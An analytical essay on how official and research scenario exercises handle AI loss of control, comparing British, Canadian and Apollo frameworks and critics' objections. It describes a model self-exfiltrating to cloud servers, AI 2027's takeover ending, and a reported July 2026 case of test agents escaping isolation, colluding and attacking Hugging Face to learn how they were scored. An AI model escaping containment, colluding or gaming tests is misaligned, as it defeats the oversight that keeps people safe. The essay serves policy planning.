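The simplest way to leave loss of control and catastrophe out of a scenario is to limit its subject, as Threshold 2030 and Korinek and colleagues did by focusing on the economy. This is reasonable, since no economic model can cover everything, but the results may not hold for AI that people cannot control.

Scenario writers can also find catastrophe implausible. The Government Office for Science made superintelligence a "wildcard" in 2023 for this reason. In a companion paper, the UK government wrote that it had too little evidence to rule out an existential threat, but that many experts thought one highly unlikely. For such a threat to arise, AI would have to outpace the measures meant to contain it, gain control of critical systems and avoid being switched off. It was reasonable to doubt in 2023 that all this would happen within seven years.

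But the Office had narrowed the choice before its experts voted, and the wording of its safety scale probably did as much as the vote to decide which futures the Office described. At the worst end of the 2023 scale, people understood AI less well, AI made biased decisions or produced harmful content, and operators had put it into some critical systems too early. The scale did not mention AI escaping human control, so none of the 13 shortlisted combinations was defined by loss of control. In *AI Scenarios 2030* the Office rewrote the scale, and at its worst end AI systems now "evade human control". Take-Off scores lowest on the new scale.

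The result also depends on who votes. Wennerberg quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic and puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He also quotes the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who gives a "maybe 20%" chance that misaligned AI will stop people from living normally within a year. When Wennerberg asked at a book talk why opponents of data centres and people worried about extinction have so little to do with each other, the audience laughed. Panels drawn from Hubinger's colleagues and from that audience would agree on very few plausible futures.

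The end date can also remove catastrophe. In Take-Off, serious harm appears only in the short outlook to 2040. The Office rightly explains that outcomes become much more uncertain after 2030, but the cut-off also makes other scenarios look safer than they are. Augmented Growth gets the best possible security score for 2030, but in its outlook, dangerous systems could spread because countries struggle to enforce safety standards. In the outlook for Transformation Economy, fully automating AI research could suddenly produce systems that are hard to keep aligned, and people will probably lose influence even if AI stays secure. A department that tests its policies only against the 2030 narratives will miss these risks. The Office could instead have ended each story at an event, such as people regaining control of the system or finding that they cannot.

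Designers also need futures in which policy still matters. The Office asks its readers how their team would meet its objectives in each scenario, and which scenario would be best for the UK. Neither question makes sense for a scenario in which everyone is dead, though the Office does not give this as a reason for leaving out extinction.

This reason is weaker than it seems, because a story that ends in catastrophe can include years of decisions before it. In *AI 2027*, people could probably still have switched off the AI in December 2027. A department could ask whether independent inspectors would have changed the committee's vote that autumn, and would not need the paragraph about 2030 to do so.

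The last reason is fear of losing the audience. Lifland knew that critics would seize on every wild event in *AI 2027*, and *AI 2040* puts some of its strangest material in an epilogue. Designers of official scenarios may have similar worries, but they rarely write them down, so there is little evidence for this explanation. Such a worry would be reasonable. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) fear that people will raise false alarms over minor incidents and that officials will then dismiss loss of control as remote and speculative.

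Playing down the dangers may not keep the audience either. Cass-Beggs and da Mota expect the public to be more confident if shown that somebody takes the risks seriously and manages them well. In a separate argument for more reliable AI, they warn that a critical failure could turn people against the technology, as the Three Mile Island accident turned Americans against nuclear power.

### Deciding what loss of control means

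Anyone centring a scenario on loss of control first has to define it. Stix and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research found that published definitions disagree. Some require superintelligence, and others only a sufficiently capable machine. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows that people might regain control, whereas the International AI Safety Report describes a situation with no clear way to regain it. A bill by two American senators includes any system that "behaves contrary to its instruction", which, read literally, covers even minor errors, such as a chatbot writing three paragraphs instead of two.

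The Apollo team collected 12 concrete scenarios from the literature and placed them on a graph. One axis shows severity, meaning how many people the event affects and how badly. The other shows persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun. From this the team derived three degrees of loss of control:

| Degree | What happens |
|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience that people can contain fairly easily, below the economic damage at which American agencies treat an event as national |
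| Bounded loss of control | Great damage or suffering that people can contain only with difficulty, and perhaps at great cost |
| Strict loss of control | The most severe and permanent outcomes, such as human extinction |

Broader exercises tend to treat loss of control as either happening or not. The Apollo scheme lets planners ask how long it would last and what would end it. Under this scheme, the attacks in Robot Insurgency are at least a bounded loss of control, the race ending of *AI 2027* is a strict one, and Take-Off ends too early to classify.

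The graph is less exact than it looks. Both axes run from 0 to 100 in arbitrary units, and the team used economic impact as a stand-in for severity and persistence, which works poorly for extinction. The team also gives no likelihoods and leaves out the gradual loss of human influence because that outcome is too uncertain. Other designers give much the same reason for leaving out catastrophe.

In Take-Off, people give the AI "significant control over critical systems", but the Office does not explain which systems or what the AI may do with them. The report by Stix and colleagues is most useful on this question. They would examine where the AI works, what it can reach and what it may do without asking. An AI that plans maintenance for a water company, for example, works in critical infrastructure. It may have a connection to the pumps, and it may or may not be able to change their settings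 without an engineer's approval. The company can cut the connection or require approval without knowing anything about the AI's goals.

The team also argues that society will almost certainly face a threat of this kind eventually. Competition will push companies and governments to give AI more access, until AI systems have enough resources and permissions that misalignment or an ordinary malfunction could cause a loss of control. Solving alignment would not prevent every malfunction. Each step is plausible, but "eventually" could mean 2028 or 2090, so the argument supports having an emergency plan but doesn't establish how soon a government will need one.

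### Separating how capable AI is from whether people control it

In March 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, and the Canadian government's Privy Council Office held a one-day meeting in Ottawa with about 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. Cass-Beggs and da Mota built the resulting scenarios, published in 2026, from three variables: how fast AI improves, how reliably people can control it, and how many developers are at the frontier.

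| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | Close to the present level and easier to control | Misuse |
| Precarious Precipice | Advanced, but short of AGI and mostly controllable | Gradual disempowerment |
| Hypercompetition | Two or more controllable superintelligences | War |
| Hyperpower | One controllable superintelligence | Global tyranny |
| Rogue ASI | One or more uncontrollable superintelligences | Existential risk |

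Three of the five scenarios include superintelligence, so readers can compare outcomes with and without human control of it. Solving alignment would turn Rogue ASI into Hypercompetition or Hyperpower, removing the danger from the AI itself but leaving war or tyranny. Readers cannot make this comparison with the 2026 British set, because its only superhuman AI is also its least secure.

Another problem with the British security scale is that it combines whether AI stays under human control with how well criminals can exploit it. Open Frontier scores 2 for security, but readers cannot tell from the number alone whether to worry about hackers, rogue systems or both. A government would respond very differently to each. The Canadian set has a separate variable for control.

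Cass-Beggs and da Mota ask readers to set likelihood aside temporarily and ask of the scenarios, "What if they occurred?" This keeps a panel from rejecting a future because it sounds strange. It doesn't help the panel choose which strange futures to include, however, because the same question could be asked about an alien invasion. For that choice, they cite the speed of recent progress, the money companies are investing and the views of credible scientists.

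Their recommendations go further than those of the British government. They want countries to prevent anyone from developing AGI or superintelligence until a legitimate process has found the global risk tolerable. Since few governments could do this alone, they suggest that smaller countries lay the groundwork for an agreement that America and China could join later.

But this set also lacks a scenario in which fairly ordinary AI systems escape control, as they do in Robot Insurgency and in two sentences of Open Frontier. In both of its scenarios without superintelligence, people mostly control the AI.

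Other researchers have tried to avoid such gaps by classifying catastrophes before writing about any of them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes an earlier scheme that sorts global catastrophes by the level of the AI (narrow, young or mature) and by who is acting (a human, an AI, a human and an AI together, many agents or nobody). Anyone who fills in the resulting 15 boxes has to consider a disaster caused by narrow AI that has no goals, which writers of takeover stories tend to forget. The grid also makes it harder to accidentally leave out an AI acting for itself, because an empty box is easy to notice.

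### What a government would need to be able to do

Mengesha and colleagues start from catastrophe and work towards a list of things a government should be able to do. Their scenarios fall into four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-enabled biological threats and AI-enabled cyberattacks. Within each class, they make three yes-or-no distinctions, such as whether somebody intended the harm, and look for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations. Where several fit, they prefer the most severe.

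Mengesha and colleagues take nearly the opposite approach to Britain's Government Office for Science, which removed combinations that seemed implausible. They try to cover every combination and refuse to weight any by likelihood. They want to avoid what happened at FEMA, the American emergency agency, where 12 of the 15 national planning scenarios were about terrorism and the list of required capabilities leaned towards terrorism as a result.

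One of their examples is a powerful AI model, not yet released, that copies itself to rented computers in the cloud. If this happened today, who would notice? Which agency would take charge, and does it have the legal power to make a cloud company shut the machines down? Officials can answer these questions without estimating the chance that a model will escape. The leaked memo in Take-Off suggests that the AI tried something very similar, but the scenario does not cover who would have responded.

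For each scenario, the researchers then judge whether each capability applies, whether the government could use it in time and whether anything else could replace it. They also score its effectiveness and side effects from 1 to 3. A government that wants capabilities it will not regret can pick those that apply, score at least 2 for effectiveness and do not have the worst side effects. A government worried mainly about extinction can consider only the most severe scenarios and keep the capabilities that have no substitute.

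In a pilot, most of these rules produced nearly the same ranking, with mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries close to the top. If this result holds up, ministers could begin preparing before they agree on how likely a catastrophe is. The exception was a rule that counted only measures able to stop the crisis. Mobilising institutions met that standard in 4 per cent of scenarios, while containing an AI system already in use met it in 32 per cent.

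Loss-of-control scenarios were especially demanding. Some required 12 of the 13 capabilities the team had rated, with no substitute for any of them. If each capability independently had a 90 per cent chance of working when needed (an invented figure), the chance that all 12 worked would be about 28 per cent. The team also judged that existing institutions could handle parts of a biological or cyber crisis without special preparation, but were less ready for loss of control.

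These results are very provisional, as the team acknowledges. Its own members gave the ratings, and they rated only 13 of the 65 important capabilities the team had identified, none more than twice. The team also found that every scenario in its collection could happen in at least two of the five worlds in *AI Scenarios 2030*, although most fit Take-Off better than Slow Burn. So the government could add these emergencies to its existing set without first accepting that a takeoff is coming.

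### Kaveh's objection that the killing is vague

Some critics think extinction scenarios skim over the hardest part of their argument. In *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, Kaveh (2026) complains that they describe at great length how a superintelligence could arise and become misaligned, but cover the killing in two or three vague paragraphs. Kaveh, a physicist and science fiction writer, has always assumed that machines could become cleverer than people, and sees the open questions as whether, how and why such machines would kill nearly everyone.

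Kaveh's main example is *AI 2027*, which compares a superintelligence to a much better chess player. Kaveh replies that the world is unlike a chessboard because moving enough material around the planet to build a machine civilisation takes a long time, however clever the planner, and a worldwide attack needs preparations that somebody might notice.

The passage Wennerberg quotes is brief. In it, the biological weapons spread unnoticed until they have infected almost everyone, and a chemical spray then triggers them. The authors do not explain how the spray reaches everyone. If it missed only one person in a thousand, about 8 million people would survive, and the AI's drones would have to find them all.

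The objection about preparation is weaker, because the AI in *AI 2027* builds its factories openly. People approve them over about two years because they trust its advice, so by 2030 it needs to hide only the weapons. Kaveh's point about materials still counts against the dates, since the robot economy has to grow extremely fast. A writer also has good reason to leave some of the attack vague, since it would be irresponsible to publish a workable plan for killing everyone with a virus. More detail would also make the particular story less likely to come true.

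Lifland concedes part of Kaveh's case about motive, since he thinks a misaligned AI would more likely than not leave some people alive. Even if Kaveh is right that extinction is very unlikely, a misaligned AI could take power and keep it, or cause a disaster that kills hundreds of millions. Kaveh says the essay is not an argument against understanding AI better before developing it much further. The objection should therefore lower a reader's confidence in the last paragraph of the race ending much more than in the loss of control that comes before it.

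Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, finds the same vagueness in warnings about extinction. He treats risk as the product of a hazard, the value exposed to it, and how vulnerable that value is. For a flood, these would be the chance that the river overflows, the houses beside it, and the damage that water does to them. Warnings about extinction describe an enormous exposure, all future human lives, but often name the hazard only as "AI".

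This is a fair complaint about a one-sentence warning, and a good reason to write scenarios. *AI 2027* describes a particular hazard, an AI that acquired its own goals in training and runs much of the economy, and a particular vulnerability, people's habit of approving whatever the AI recommends. Both are specific enough for readers to argue about, even if they find them unconvincing.

### The objection that catastrophe is a distraction

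Other critics want less attention to catastrophe. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, calls talk of existential risk "a highly convenient way" to avoid dealing with harms that people already know about. She finds it suspicious that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX called for a slowdown in September 2026, just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines. The technology critic Paris Marx, whom Wennerberg quotes, dismisses apocalyptic scenarios as a "science fictional storyline" that makes the companies' products seem more powerful. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, agrees that AI carries many real risks, but argues that the constant focus on the end of the world has made things worse.

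Müller and Spielkamp give the most developed version of this criticism in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. They write for AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates the effects of automated systems, and say they take long-term risks seriously. They object to three habits of thought. The first is treating superintelligence as inevitable, so that people ask how to align it instead of whether to build it. The second is presenting guesses about unprecedented events as if they were measured probabilities. The third is choosing a danger that everybody opposes, such as extinction, which looks neutral but pushes aside disputes about rights and power.

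The reasoning they criticise relies heavily on arithmetic. Suppose that a project lowers the chance of extinction by 1 percentage point, and that a trillion people might live in the future. The project then saves 10 billion lives on average, more than the number of people now alive, so by this measure no hospital or court case is worth as much. The result depends almost entirely on those two numbers, and nobody can check either. Müller and Spielkamp add that this way of thinking suits AI companies, because it directs attention to dangers that do not threaten their present business.

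Their criticism applies well to that calculation but less well to most scenarios about loss of control. Cass-Beggs and da Mota base their argument on a government's duty to protect its citizens, and Mengesha and colleagues give no probabilities. *AI 2040* tries to show that superintelligence in the next few years is not inevitable. The companies' motives are also weak evidence about whether the danger is real. Wennerberg does not judge the predictions themselves and is willing to assume that safety researchers sincerely believe them.

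The claim about distraction is a causal one, and these critics offer limited evidence for it. Müller and Spielkamp cite $336 million that the foundation Open Philanthropy has directed to AI safety research. This shows that the field has attracted a lot of money, but not that the money would otherwise have gone to investigating biased algorithms. Attention may be scarcer than money. For example, a parliamentary committee that devotes its only hearing of the year to extinction cannot also use it to examine welfare systems that wrongly accuse people of fraud.

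Scenario designers could answer part of the criticism by including more kinds of catastrophe. Müller and Spielkamp suggest a path on which human rights violations erode democracy, weaker democracies fail to cooperate, and the world cannot deal with an existential threat. They think this is about as plausible as misalignment and complain that it gets far less attention. This path would make a good scenario and would connect the harms that AlgorithmWatch investigates today to the disasters that its opponents fear.

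### The July 2026 break-in and the test of plausibility

Some events that scenario designers once left out as implausible have now happened on a small scale. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR's independent investigation, published in August 2026, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, and they seem to have done so mainly to learn how the test was scored.

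A panel can no longer exclude a scenario merely because its AI agents evade their isolation, cooperate in large numbers and attack an outside company without permission, since agents far from superintelligent have now done so. The short passage about rogue systems in Open Frontier now looks more realistic, and the lack of any such future in the Canadian set looks like a mistake. It is less clear that these events refute the Centre for Future Generations, which ruled out misalignment only in futures where AI has not sped up AI research. By the autumn of 2026, METR thought that AI had probably sped up this research at Anthropic.

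The incident is much weaker evidence for a takeover. Of the three conditions in the British companion paper, the agents met only something like the first, by getting past the measures meant to contain them. Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure such as a power grid, and investigators could study what the agents had done and why. The incident was probably a deviation on Apollo's scale. Trying to find out how a test is scored is very different from Agent-4's long-term plan to gain power, although both could result from training that rewards success above all.

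Suppose an official thought in 2025 that there was a 10 per cent chance of agents escaping and cooperating like this by 2030, and a 5 per cent chance that, if they did, they would go on to seize something vital and keep it. She would have put the chance of the whole sequence at 0.5 per cent. Now that the first part has happened, she should raise that to about 5 per cent, unless the details give her a reason to change her second estimate. The tenfold increase is a strong reason to move the scenario out of the wildcards, but she would still expect it not to happen.

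The dispute is now over the second number. In October, Lehmann (2026) interviewed Jerry Kaplan for *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* about what the rogue-agent incidents had and had not shown, and Kaplan still thought the "doomers" were wrong. A useful next scenario would start with agents no more capable than those of July 2026, let them escape, and work through what they would need to stay out for a month. The agents would need computers, money to pay for them and a way to avoid notice, and the people hunting them would need the legal powers that Mengesha and colleagues ask about.
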